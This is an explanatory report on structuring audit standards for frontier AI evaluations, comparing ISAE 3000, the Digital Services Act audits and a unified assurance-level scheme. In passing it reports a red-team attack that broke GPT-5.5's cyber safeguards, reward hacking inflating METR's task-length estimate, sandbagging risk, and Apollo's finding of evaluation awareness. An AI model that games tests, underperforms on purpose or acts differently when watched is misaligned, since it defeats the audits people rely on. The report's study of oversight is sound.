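# How audit standards for frontier AI evaluations should be structured: general principles, specialised procedures or one unified standard

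## What an audit standard does and what frontier AI evaluations measure

An audit standard is a published text that tells an independent auditor how to plan an engagement, gather evidence, reach a conclusion and report it. Accountants have worked under such standards for decades. Audits of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems that run on them, are far newer and have no settled standard yet. The companies that develop these models publish claims about what the models cannot do and how well their protections work. An insurer, a hospital or a government department that wants to rely on such a claim usually cannot check it, because the details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. An outside auditor can check it for them. It is still undecided whether auditors should follow one standard for every kind of test, or general rules of assurance joined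 to separate procedures for each kind.

Suppose a company announces, shortly before a release, "This model gives novices no meaningful help with a dangerous task, and its safeguards hold." The task might be culturing a pathogen or breaking into a power company's control network. No single test could confirm this claim, which helps show why it is hard to choose between general principles, specialised procedures and one unified standard.

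### The parts of an audit

Auditors call the company in the example the responsible party, because it is accountable for the thing the claim describes. ICAEW's *three party relationship*, a guide from a British accountancy institute, adds the practitioner, who is the independent auditor, and the users who rely on the auditor's report. Brown (2026), of the AI audit firm BABL AI, lists five roles in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, adding the party that commissions the audit and the party that does the measuring. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a company might commission the audit of its own model, while a specialist laboratory does the testing and regulators and customers use the report.

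The auditor's job depends on who tests the model. Accountants call it an attestation engagement when the company runs the tests and the auditor checks the company's account of them, and a direct engagement when the auditor tests the model. External assessments of frontier models mix the two. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes some assessors who re-run a developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring, and others who use their own methods.

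Either way, the auditor needs criteria, which are the benchmarks for measuring the claim. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the general international standard for audits of anything other than past financial results, lists five properties that make criteria suitable: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. "No meaningful help" fails at least the last of these. Brown makes the same point about fairness. An auditor can check whether a system's selection rates stay within a defined tolerance under a named standard, but can't audit the statement that the system is fair. The invented company would have to commit itself to a claim such as that, in a trial, novices who use the model complete the task at most five percentage points more often than novices who have only an internet search. The five is arbitrary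 here, and somebody has to defend the real number. Brown notes that financial auditors can use criteria issued by a recognised body, while most criteria in AI auditing are still written for the particular audit, so the AI auditor must also judge whether the criteria are suitable.

The evidence has to be sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is of the right quality). Ten thousand multiple-choice answers about microbiology may be sufficient but still be the wrong kind of evidence about what a novice can do in a laboratory. The practitioner who assesses the evidence has to be competent, sceptical and independent of the company. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) gives a simple example of independence failing in substance, where the firm that examines a set of safety controls also helped to design them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has a stake in the matter.

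### Two levels of assurance

Assurance is the practitioner's evidence-based conclusion about whether the claim meets the criteria. Accountants give assurance at two levels, which differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the practitioner accepts.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor works until that risk is acceptably low and then states a positive opinion. For the invented claim, the opinion might read, "In our opinion, the company's statement is fairly stated in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion negatively, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's statement is materially wrong."

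Readers can easily mistake the negative form for a finding that nothing is wrong. Its value depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked, so a limited-assurance report under ISAE 3000 ordinarily describes the work in more detail than a reasonable-assurance report does. The work must also raise users' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence for the agreed level of assurance may have to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw from the engagement.

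Neither level measures how safe a model is. As *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out, an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor. The paper also uses "limited assurance" in its own way, to name the lowest of its four proposed levels, which typically involves a few weeks of testing with modest access to company information. It concedes that some other fields would not count such an engagement as an audit. Readers who see the term in an AI report therefore need to find out which scale the auditor used.

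### Three things that people call standards

Arguments about "AI standards" often run together three kinds of text.

Some texts place requirements on the company. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers policies, risk processes and documentation. A certificate shows that the company's management system conforms to the standard, but not how the model behaves. Brown gives the example of a firm with excellent governance documents whose hiring model still produces biased results. A rule that the invented company must run a trial with novices before every release would also be a requirement on the company.

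Other texts describe methods of testing, including how to choose the tasks, how many times to run them and how to score the answers. A recent example is *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

The remaining kind of rule applies to the auditor, and "audit standard" in this report always means rules of this kind. They cover independence, the amount of evidence, the use of outside experts, the wording of conclusions, and what to do when a company refuses access. If auditors have good rules but companies face no requirements, an auditor can still check a company against its own promises, but not against an external standard of what is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat meaningful safety and security standards for companies as a precondition of useful audits.

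The dispute over structure is mostly about whether an audit standard should require auditors to follow specific testing methods or leave those methods to separate technical guidance that auditors may consult.

### What each kind of evaluation measures

Here, as in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), an evaluation is a single test or measurement, and an assessment is a broader judgement that may also draw on documents, interviews and a review of how the company works. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any analysis of a model's or a company's properties. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats an audit as a formal process that includes particular evaluations, and the invented claim needs several of them.

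A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester has set it up to perform well. For the dangerous task, a tester might ask the model about failed laboratory steps or have it try to break into a simulated network. If the model cannot do or explain any of the difficult steps, it probably cannot help a novice with them, which supports the claim of "no meaningful help". If it can, the claim might still be true, because a novice may not know what to ask or may lack the manual skill to use the answer.

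A human uplift trial is the only one of these tests that directly measures whether a model helps novices. Researchers give one group of novices the model and another group the status quo, such as an internet search, and compare how well they do. If 30% of the people with the model finish the task but 28% of the others do too, the model has made little difference. Researchers will usually have to substitute a harmless task for the dangerous one.

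Checking the claim "its safeguards hold" requires a safeguard test, in which testers act as people trying to misuse the model and attack its filters, monitors and trained refusals. The claim means little unless the company specifies which attackers the safeguards hold against. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that drew forbidden cyber content across all the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that maintained the pattern across turns of a conversation. A tester who tried only a few crude requests could have accurately reported that the safeguards resisted them.

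Propensity tests measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, and their place in the example is less obvious. One might measure how often the model gives hazardous detail in response to innocent questions. Another might measure whether the model deliberately underperforms when a high score would have consequences. Evidence that it does would cast doubt on every other test in the file. OpenAI's playbook expressly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims of this kind.

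The wording of the invented claim also obscures how its two halves depend on each other. "No meaningful help" could describe the model with its safeguards on or off. If they were off, the company is claiming that the model lacks the ability, and the safeguards hardly matter for this task. If they were on, the first half of the claim is true only while the second half is. The International Network tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were enabled and to justify the choice. An auditor would have to establish which reading the company means before accepting the engagement, because the two readings require different evidence.

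No test directly determines whether to release the model. A judgement about deployment risk draws on all of the evaluations and on other evidence. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual sequence inside companies. Staff first assess whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they apply safeguards, assess how well those work, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends partly on who will have access and what else is happening in the world. An outside reviewer can trace the reasoning from the evidence to a claim much like the invented one. The Forum tells reviewers to look for faults such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence and being overconfident about what an attacker cannot do.

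### Whether a result can bear the claim

A test can produce a precise number that doesn't support any conclusion. Evaluators have a few terms for the ways this happens, and much of the disagreement over audit standards depends on them.

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same answer. Models vary from run to run, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. If a model succeeds at a task 60% of the time, a test of 20 independent attempts has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so one auditor may report 50% and another 70% without either having made a mistake. Small samples are especially weak support for claims that something does not happen. After zero successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence, since (1 − p)²⁰ =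 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.14. At that rate, someone who can try ten times and recognise success has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI recommends that reports give the expected cost of a success where they can, because a low success rate may still matter if attempts are cheap.

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a quiz about pathogens, which may measure the ability to help make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. A score can also misrepresent a model's ability when the model exploits a loophole in the task, which is known as reward hacking. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came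 from reward hacking, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

External validity concerns whether a result holds outside the test. A sound trial might show that 100 students with two days and a harmless stand-in task gained nothing from a model. That result would be much weaker evidence about whether a motivated group with six months would gain anything. More repetitions would not fix this, so a standard that required only larger samples would not address external validity.

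Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless, so a company that wants a reassuring result has little incentive to do it well. In one of the UK institute's simulated cyber attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. The score at any one budget is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers can also overstate a model's ability by tuning their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported result. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends reserving a fifth to a third of the questions for the final result and keeping them unseen until then.

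Elicitation includes choosing a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model carries out a task. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber tests when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long session, which kept the relevant details available. Two auditors could test the same model on the same tasks with different harnesses and disagree about whether it is dangerous, so "the model" in the invented claim is also ambiguous.

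Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be the hardest of these problems. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead to the removal of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it took the situation for an alignment test, so it may not behave as well when it believes a situation is real. The International Network warns that a model may also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, and that measuring this remains an open research problem. An auditor of the invented claim who sees a low capability score therefore has to ask whether the model was unable to help or held back.

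### Four positions on how to write the standard

Everyone in the debate accepts that audits need independence, competence and honest reporting. They disagree about how much of the material above belongs in the auditor's rules, and in what form.

1. Use the existing general standard. Brown holds that ISAE 3000 already supplies the rules for the auditor, and that the AI field should put its effort into criteria, guidance and training.
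2. Write one unified standard for frontier AI, with a single process and a single scale of confidence. Brundage and colleagues come closest to this, though they reject a one-size-fits-all approach to individual audits.
3. Write a layered standard, with general principles in one text and specialised procedures attached for each kind of evaluation.
4. Write the procedures method by method first, and leave the general text until the methods have matured. The International Network does not argue for this as a policy, but its guidance proceeds in that way: it covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and leaves safeguard tests, propensity tests and uplift trials for possible later publications.

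Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, which gives the choice of audit standard a practical deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai worries that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of vastly different rigour, since nobody has defined who may carry them out or what independence requires. OpenAI has already begun to place outside assessors within the company. It acknowledged in November that no standards exist for such embedded evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

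## The case for using the existing general assurance standard

The companies that signed the White House accord have until the end of December to hire auditors, and those auditors could use the accountancy profession's existing standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised). It has applied to assurance reports since December 2015, and its examples of possible subjects include a company's sustainability record and its compliance with a law. Brown argues that a claim about an AI system is another such subject.

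Brown accepts the common objection that AI systems are dynamic in ways that balance sheets are not, but he thinks the difference matters less than it seems. In a financial audit, someone independent gives an opinion on a claim based on the evidence for it, and the same structure can be used for claims about any subject. In his scheme, testers produce evidence about an AI system, and a practitioner judges whether it supports what the company has said. Accountants have spent decades settling how independent the practitioner must be, how firms control the quality of their work and what a report must contain. Brown worries that AI policy groups will write weaker versions of the same rules. His example is Virginia, where in April 2026 the legislature ordered a study of how independent organisations might verify AI models. He thinks ISAE 3000 already provides the structure for nearly all of the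 study's questions.

Brown has a commercial interest in this view because his firm sells audits under ISAE 3000, and so do the professional bodies that share it. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), which announced a joint paper with the American institute, presents accountants' existing standards and tools as ready for AI. Practitioners interviewed in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* were more guarded. They expect AI audits to resemble SOC 2 reports, which cover a service provider's security controls, but concede that there is no comprehensive framework for choosing criteria. One of them uses the term "scope negotiation" for the stage where the vendor works out what the audit will cover.

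### One claim under ISAE 3000

The invented company could make a narrower version of its claim: "In our trial, novices who used the model completed a harmless stand-in task at most five percentage points more often than novices who had only an internet search." The company is the responsible party, and it is also the engaging party because it pays for the audit. A specialist laboratory ran the trial, so it is the measurer. An audit firm is the practitioner, and the intended user might be an insurer deciding whether to cover the company.

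Under ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued in 2013, the laboratory needs its own reasonable basis for the result and cannot substitute the audit for its own checks. If the audit firm brings in a biostatistician, it must check that person's competence and objectivity, learn enough about the field to follow the work, agree on its scope and judge whether it is adequate. The firm remains solely responsible for the conclusion. Under the standard's guidance, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if users such as the insurer helped select the criteria, so the insurer would do well to dispute the five-point limit before the audit begins.

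The auditor also has to decide, before accepting the work, whether the criteria are suitable. The five-point claim has trouble with all five tests.

- Relevance: the results have to help users make decisions. The insurer is worried about pathogens, so the trial helps only to the extent that the stand-in task resembles the dangerous one.
- Completeness: the criteria must not omit anything that could change the user's decision. The claim does not specify whether the safeguards were on, how long people had, or whether people with some training gained more than novices did.
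- Neutrality: the results have to be free from bias, but the company chose both the task and the limit. If 97% of novices can do the task with a search engine, no model could add more than three points.
- Understandability: a reader may take "at most five points" to mean a small effect. A rise from 1% to 5% would satisfy the limit, and it is a fivefold increase.
- Reliability: different practitioners who apply the criteria in similar circumstances should get reasonably consistent results.

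The reliability problem is partly one of sample size. Suppose the model makes no difference and 30% of people complete the task with or without it. With 100 people in each group, the measured difference has a standard error of √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 6.5 percentage points, so one honest laboratory could report a gain of eight points and another a loss of four. A laboratory that wanted an 80% chance of confirming the claim, and at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true effect was five points or more, would need about 1,040 people in each group. An auditor who applied ISAE 3000 conscientiously would notice the problem, but the standard does not give the number of participants or a method for calculating it. This is roughly the division of labour that Brown has in mind.

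Criteria are established if a law prescribes them or a recognised body issued them after a transparent process. ISAE 3000 lets the auditor presume that established criteria are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. The company wrote the five-point limit itself, so the limit is specially developed, and the auditor has to make sure that it does not mislead users. Ideally, the auditor would also get the insurer to acknowledge that the limit suits the insurer's purpose.

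All this describes an attestation engagement, in which the auditor checks measurements made by the laboratory. ISAE 3000's requirements are specific to such engagements. If the audit firm ran the trial itself, the engagement would be direct, and the firm could use the standard only "adapted and supplemented as necessary". Evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute usually test models themselves, so ISAE 3000 offers the least ready-made guidance for the kind of work they usually do.

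This leaves the words "its safeguards hold" from the company's original claim. If there are no suitable criteria for that half, the auditor may report on the trial alone and make clear that the report does not cover the rest. Under the guidance, auditors should consider whether the company has left out something more significant than what it put forward, but they use their own judgement about how much weight to give this.

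### The Digital Services Act audits

Auditors have already used ISAE 3000 on a large scale for companies that run on algorithms. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The requirement arose partly from distrust of what platforms published about themselves. Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that critics had frequently questioned whether that data was complete and called for ways to verify it.

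*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. The auditor must reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each legal obligation, with reasonable assurance. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor bases the criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies, tests the platform's internal controls, and must justify the size of any sample. The auditor needs to test the algorithms themselves only if it has reasonable doubts or considers the tests necessary. Separate articles cover how to audit a platform's risk assessments, its measures to reduce risk, and its response to crises.

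Brown writes that the Commission explicitly benchmarked these rules to ISAE 3000 and referred to ISQM 1, the accountants' standard for quality management within firms, but the regulation's articles and recitals name neither. Its report template has lines for auditors to list whichever auditing and quality standards they applied. The ideas are close, since the regulation divides the risk of a wrong conclusion into the same three components as ISAE 3000. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023), the version sent to the EU's member states, records that some large audit firms had wanted to apply existing standards. The Commission allowed this but added its own methods for the most novel obligations. The audits therefore show that accountants could work under ISAE 3000, but not that the regulator thought it sufficient.

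EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 Digital Services Act audits, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first audit cycle with the second, though KPMG is reviewing its own work as well as its competitors'.

| | First cycle (2024) | Second cycle (2025) |
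|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Overall opinions: negative | 84% | 83% |

A platform can satisfy dozens of obligations and still get a negative overall opinion for failing one, so the overall opinions barely changed even though the share of negative conclusions on single obligations nearly halved. An insurer who read only the overall opinions would have learned very little about how these companies differ.

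KPMG also found that 17 of the first reports were based on ISAE 3000. It could not tell which standard the auditors had used for the other two reports, on Wikimedia and X.

### Where the auditors struggled

Brown thinks the accountancy firms that did these audits coped well with procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. But he says they were not ready to assess how algorithms behave, because there were hardly any criteria for it and each firm had to write its own based on the law.

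In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found that EY's report on Facebook used the text of the law as the audit criteria and added the company's own definitions where it had any. EY's contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation. The law requires platforms to act against users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, for instance, and Facebook's definition starts at seven infringements in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel finds this surprisingly lenient and thinks auditors should decide what the law requires. But the regulation gives them little reason to challenge such definitions. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about that benchmark, the auditor must still conclude "positive with comments". Under a similar rule for frontier AI, the invented company could set its limit at 20 points instead of five and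 risk only a critical comment.

The auditors also tested the same obligation in different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Platforms have to let users change how content is recommended to them. For YouTube, EY reported that it had compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. For Facebook, EY reported that the settings existed and were easy to reach, which is a much weaker check. KPMG stated that it could not get enough evidence about TikTok's settings for the whole period. Platforms are also banned from targeting advertisements at minors. EY reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" but gave no figure. For Facebook, it accepted the age that users had entered.

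Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok, whose auditor was open about the limits of its work, got worse conclusions than platforms whose auditors made claims without supporting figures. Such a pattern would reward less careful auditing. But they had only four reports and could not see the confidential annexes, which may contain the missing figures.

EY went further in its report on YouTube and declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. He also objects that EY and KPMG gave no conclusion on several of the most important obligations because the Commission was already investigating them.

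FTI Consulting audited X despite an open investigation and reported no evidence of robust risk assessments. Holznagel considers this the more ambitious audit, but allows that X may simply have been less compliant. It was also one of the two audits that did not use ISAE 3000. X then switched to BDO, which audited it in 2025 under ISAE 3000. By KPMG's count, none of BDO's conclusions on individual obligations was negative, but its overall opinion was, because of the number of open investigations. For Facebook and Instagram, open investigations led the auditor to give no overall opinion. The auditors of all three platforms were responding to the same kind of problem, but a reader could hardly tell from the outcomes. The standard clearly didn't make the audits consistent, though one platform's change of auditor is not enough evidence that ISAE 3000 makes them softer.

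Brown blames the trouble on missing criteria rather than on the framework, which is partly right. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who lacks evidence should withhold a conclusion, as KPMG did for parts of the TikTok audit. But the standard also requires suitable criteria. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify, and an auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable must normally refuse the engagement. The auditors accepted "frequently" anyway. A likely reason is that ISAE 3000 lets them presume that criteria written into law are suitable. If so, the framework contributed to the use of weak criteria, and an AI law that required "adequate safeguards" without defining them could produce the same result.

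A frontier AI company will soon be audited under these rules. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and its new duties begin in January 2027. The first audit report is due within about a year of that and will cover duties such as protecting minors and elections, but not a developer's claims about dangerous capabilities.

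### Why Brown does not rely on ISO/IEC 42001

Accredited bodies already certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. Brown thinks the certificate is useful but serves a different purpose from assurance under ISAE 3000. An ISO auditor who visited the invented company would look at who approves the trials, how staff record the results and what happens when a model exceeds the limit. The company could do all of this properly and still have a model that raises novices' success rate by 20 points. An ISAE 3000 auditor would check whether the claim about five points is true.

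Brown therefore wants companies to have both. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance has to understand the controls behind the company's figures, and a well-run management system makes that easier. Standards bodies are also working on technical standards for AI systems, but Brown expects these to take time and thinks that some claims will always be too new or too specific for a fixed checklist.

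An audit under ISAE 3000 can turn into a review of management if the criteria only concern procedure, so choosing it over ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee that anyone examines the model. When EY audited YouTube's risk assessment, for example, it inspected the company's scoring criteria and thresholds, but Holznagel could find no sign that EY had made its own judgement of the risks. That is close to what an ISO auditor would do.

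### Whether filling the gaps means writing procedures

Brown concedes that three things needed to apply ISAE 3000 to AI are missing: suitable criteria for technical claims, guidance on systems whose outputs vary at random, and enough people who understand both assurance and AI evaluation. He regards all three as extensions of the standard, but it is unclear whether anyone could supply them without writing the specialised procedures that a layered standard would contain.

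Criteria are formally separate from audit procedures, since they apply to the company's claim and not to the auditor's work. In practice it is hard to write one without the other. To fix the five-point claim, somebody has to specify the task, the time allowed, the number of participants, the state of the safeguards and how to count partial success. Those details make up most of a procedure for human uplift trials. A criterion for "its safeguards hold" would instead have to specify the attackers' skill, budget and time, and very little of the first criterion would carry over.

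Random variation leads to the same conclusion. Brown asks how many outputs make a sufficient sample, and how uncertainty in a measurement relates to a material misstatement. If the trial has 100 people in each group and finds a gain of three points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +16. The company's sentence is true of its trial, so an auditor might give a clean opinion on it, although the data are compatible with a gain three times as large as the five-point limit. Guidance could require the company to state the interval, or require the auditor to treat the claim as unsupported unless the whole interval is below five. To check the result of an automated capability test, the auditor can often run the questions again. No one will repeat a trial with 2,000 people for an audit, so the auditor would have to examine how the laboratory recruited participants, assigned them to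 groups and kept its records.

Competence is the gap that a general rule could most plausibly fill. Under ISAE 3000, the partner in charge must have extensive training in assurance, work in a firm with a system of quality control, and know the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion. A small evaluation laboratory would probably lack the assurance training, and an accountancy firm would probably lack the knowledge of AI. Brown proposes joint training and mixed teams. An EY partner quoted by the Journal of Accountancy describes pairing each auditor with an IT specialist. Neither idea needs a separate rule for each kind of test, although a team that can judge a laboratory trial may not know how to judge an attack on a model's filters.

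Much of what Brown asks for would therefore amount to specialised procedures. He and supporters of a layered standard would still disagree, mostly about whether auditors must follow these procedures. He asks for "interpretive guidance", and values ISAE 3000 because it is based on principles. Explanatory guidance within ISAE 3000 imposes no requirements of its own. But ISAE 3000 also allows for subject-specific standards that auditors must follow alongside it, so the profession could make AI procedures compulsory without replacing it.

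The platform audits give some support to binding rules. Auditors could mostly decide whether to test the algorithms, and Holznagel saw no sign of broad empirical testing. Yet the regulation contained binding methods for auditing risk assessments, and he found the audits of these among the shallowest. Most of the detail in those rules concerns how a platform assessed its risks, and the auditors reviewed that process as required. A binding procedure seems to help only if it makes the auditor test how the algorithm behaves. Solarova and colleagues propose such a procedure, in which auditors simulate users and record how the algorithm responds, for example to check whether minors see advertisements based on their behaviour. They also warn that overly detailed rules could fail to keep up with constantly changing algorithms.

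## The case for one unified standard for frontier AI audits

The Digital Services Act audits were hard to compare, and supporters of a unified standard want frontier AI audits to avoid the same problem. Under such a standard, every auditor would follow the same process, express confidence on the same scale and use the same report structure.

The White House accord could soon produce it again. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies that signed the accord have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, a month after their deadline for hiring auditors. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should audit against.

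Suppose the invented company and two rivals each commission an audit, and an insurer receives all three reports. One auditor gives limited assurance under ISAE 3000, another reports "no critical issues" after two months of testing, and the third awards eight points out of ten. The insurer can't tell which company is safest or which audit was most thorough. Brundage and colleagues argue that this favours careless companies, which can make the same safety claims as careful ones at lower cost. With a shared scale, the insurer could charge less to insure a model that had passed a more thorough audit, and a health ministry could refuse to buy any model audited below a certain level.

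A common process would also make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. At present they mostly negotiate the terms of each assessment privately. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators who, without uniform rules, face a lopsided balance of power and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. A common scale also makes it possible to check the auditors. If two teams rate the same evidence very differently, something is wrong with a team or with the scale, but nobody would notice if each team used its own scale.

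### Judging a company by one of its parts

Brundage and colleagues' other main argument is that auditors should examine the whole company. They call it an "abstraction error" to reach a wrong conclusion about a company's overall risk by treating one part of the company as sufficient evidence, which can happen even when the finding about that part is correct. They describe four ways this can happen, all of which could affect the invented company.

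- Portfolio blindness: the auditor tests the public model, but the company's researchers use a more capable version with fewer restrictions.
- Configuration drift: a week after the audit, the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new search tool.
- Non-compositional safety: the model refuses the dangerous request in a single chat, but answers when a program breaks the request into harmless-looking steps.
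- Boundary mismatch: the public product is well defended, but the servers that store the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any safeguards.

To avoid these errors, auditors would look at a company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Records of how the company used its hardware might reveal an undisclosed training run. Interviews about governance help auditors decide how far to trust the company's documents, for example by showing who wrote them and under what pressure.

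A wider audit is also harder to do well. Reuel, a Stanford researcher and co-author of the paper, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the result. "It's a mess," she said. An auditor who examines a whole company may therefore ask the right question but get only a vague answer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to combine the evidence into an assessment of a company's overall risk, and call for research on one.

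### The eight principles and the four levels

The paper sets out eight design principles. Auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would examine the company as a whole and state a level of assurance. They would have enough access to support that level, under arrangements that protect the company's secrets. They would keep monitoring the company, so that a conclusion lapses when its assumptions no longer hold. They would have to be independent experts, follow a rigorous and traceable process, and report their results clearly.

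The levels of assurance are the main reason audits can be compared. At each higher AI Assurance Level (AAL), the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. The dates and costs below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, through an interface for sending queries, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; some key staff | Most of what the company says | In three weeks of testing, no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Now |
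| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; unredacted safety documents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their internals; any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027 |
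| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware samples and short-notice inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | The company keeps to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Their dates for the top two levels depend on large investments beginning soon. They describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible.

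Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 could help an auditor catch selective reporting in the trial with novices. Suppose the model really raises novices' success rate from 30% to 38%, which breaks the company's five-point limit. A trial with 100 people in each group would have about a 33% chance of showing a gain of five points or less. If the company ran five such trials and published only the one with the smallest gain, its chance of having a result within the limit would be 1 − 0.67⁵, or about 86%. An AAL-1 auditor, who relies heavily on the company's account, could easily miss the other four trials. An AAL-2 auditor would have testing logs and staff interviews, and the paper lists cherry-picked results among the problems AAL-2 can detect.

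A company that deleted the logs and coached its staff could probably still deceive an AAL-2 auditor. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and made the engines run cleaner during them. The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are meant to detect this kind of cheating. At AAL-3, auditors should catch most concealment, though Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical outsider would still not rely on the auditors' conclusions when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side has to assume that the other will cheat if it can.

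The rules on independence also tighten at each level. An AAL-1 auditor makes standard disclosures about conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds accreditation, limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay. But payment rules do not stop auditors from coming to share a company's outlook during a long engagement. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls placing auditors alongside a company's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues suggest embedded auditors as one way to achieve continuous monitoring, so the arrangement that lets auditors see the most could also make them more reluctant to criticise.

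### How far the proposal is unified

Brundage and colleagues want much less uniformity than "one standard" might suggest. They reject a single kind of audit because a customer choosing a product and a government verifying a treaty need different things, and they describe the levels as a menu.

Every audit would follow the same steps, from agreeing the scope, through gathering and verifying evidence, to reporting. The levels, the main contents of the report and, as far as possible, the contract terms would also be standard. Auditors would work from criteria set in advance, although the paper concedes that no accepted set of criteria for frontier AI is detailed enough yet.

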